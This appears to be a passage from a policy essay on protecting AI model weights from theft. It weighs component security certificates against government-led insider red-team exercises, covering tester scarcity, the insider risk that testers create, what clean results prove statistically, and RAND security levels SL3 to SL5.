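If attempted attacks are better evidence, a standard could drop certificates and require only the attacks. Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by US intelligence and military agencies. The teams would use unpublished software flaws, break-ins and deception, and would test with insiders' credentials. Companies would have to repair critical flaws quickly. Such a team attacks the system as it is running, including forgotten backups and badly chosen settings,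 and it can attack a new accelerator on the day it arrives. The government would choose the testers, so a company couldn't pick a lenient team.

However, a red team is poor at finding some of the flaws that certification is supposed to catch. It looks for the quickest way in, so it has little reason to study a random number generator that fails in one card out of 10,000. Requiring every AI company to examine the same HSM from scratch would also waste a lot of scarce expertise.

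The supply of skilled testers may be the tightest limit. Suppose an exercise takes 20 people three months. A company that holds one every quarter would keep 20 people busy all year, and five such companies would need 100. At SL4, RAND wants red teams with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. It also wants each company to have a security team of about 100, including at least ten people with hands-on experience of state-level attacks. Testers and defenders would have to come from the same small group of specialists.

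The tests also create new insiders, because the testers learn the system's weakest points and hold working credentials. A company can have them steal a decoy file of random numbers instead of the weights, but they will still know how they did it. Foreign companies may be unwilling to give this knowledge to US agencies.

A few clean results also prove less than they seem to. Suppose that a competent team has a 50 per cent chance of success in each exercise. The chance that four independent exercises in a row all fail is

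0.5^4 ≈ 6 per cent

so a clean year is not quite enough to rule out a system that an insider would rob every second time. Three clean years, or twelve exercises, are similarly weak evidence against a 20 per cent chance of success, because 0.8^12 is about 7 per cent. By then the company will have replaced much of the system anyway.

### Certificates alongside tests with published effort

The remaining option is to require both certificates for components and insider tests of the whole system. The laboratory checks the ciphers and random numbers once for all buyers, so the red team can spend its time on the people, settings and connections that laboratories don't examine.

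Outsiders could interpret the result only if the company published how much effort went into the test. The company might report, for example, that four testers with a researcher's login and a technician's access to the machine room worked for a total of twelve person-months and did not succeed. It would also list the roles it tested, including any combination of two, and the testers' skills and equipment. It could keep the methods secret, for the same reason that smartcard laboratories do. If the testers succeeded, it could publish the result after repairing the flaw.

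The rule would also have to define a successful attack. RAND doubts that 1 per cent of a model's weights would be much use to a thief, so a standard might count only the theft of more than that. It must also count stealing or misusing the key to the encrypted weights.

This is the most expensive of the four uses, because the company pays for both kinds of evidence, and it relies on the same scarce testers. It is also less clear in law than a certificate, because two sides can argue for a long time about whether a team was "elite" or its funding "substantial", in RAND's terms. A standard could reduce these disputes by specifying a minimum number of person-months and the roles to test, and by having someone other than the company appoint the team. Smaller developers could share a team or test less often.

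The expense looks justified for SL3. Attackers at that level include employees working alone, and a well-funded team with an employee's login can try most of what a lone employee could do. A year without a successful theft would be modest evidence of security, but it would apply to the relevant kind of attacker and to the system in use.

No affordable test for SL5 can reproduce the attacker. A thousand people working for two years put in 2,000 person-years, while 20 testers working for three months put in five, or 1/400 of that. Giving the testers the design and source code makes up some of the difference, as open samples do for a smartcard laboratory, but probably not all of it. If the testers succeeded, they would show that the company is not at SL5, but if they failed, it could still fall short. The company would then have to rely on keeping the system small enough to check and on limits,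 such as the one on bandwidth, that still hold when other defences have failed.
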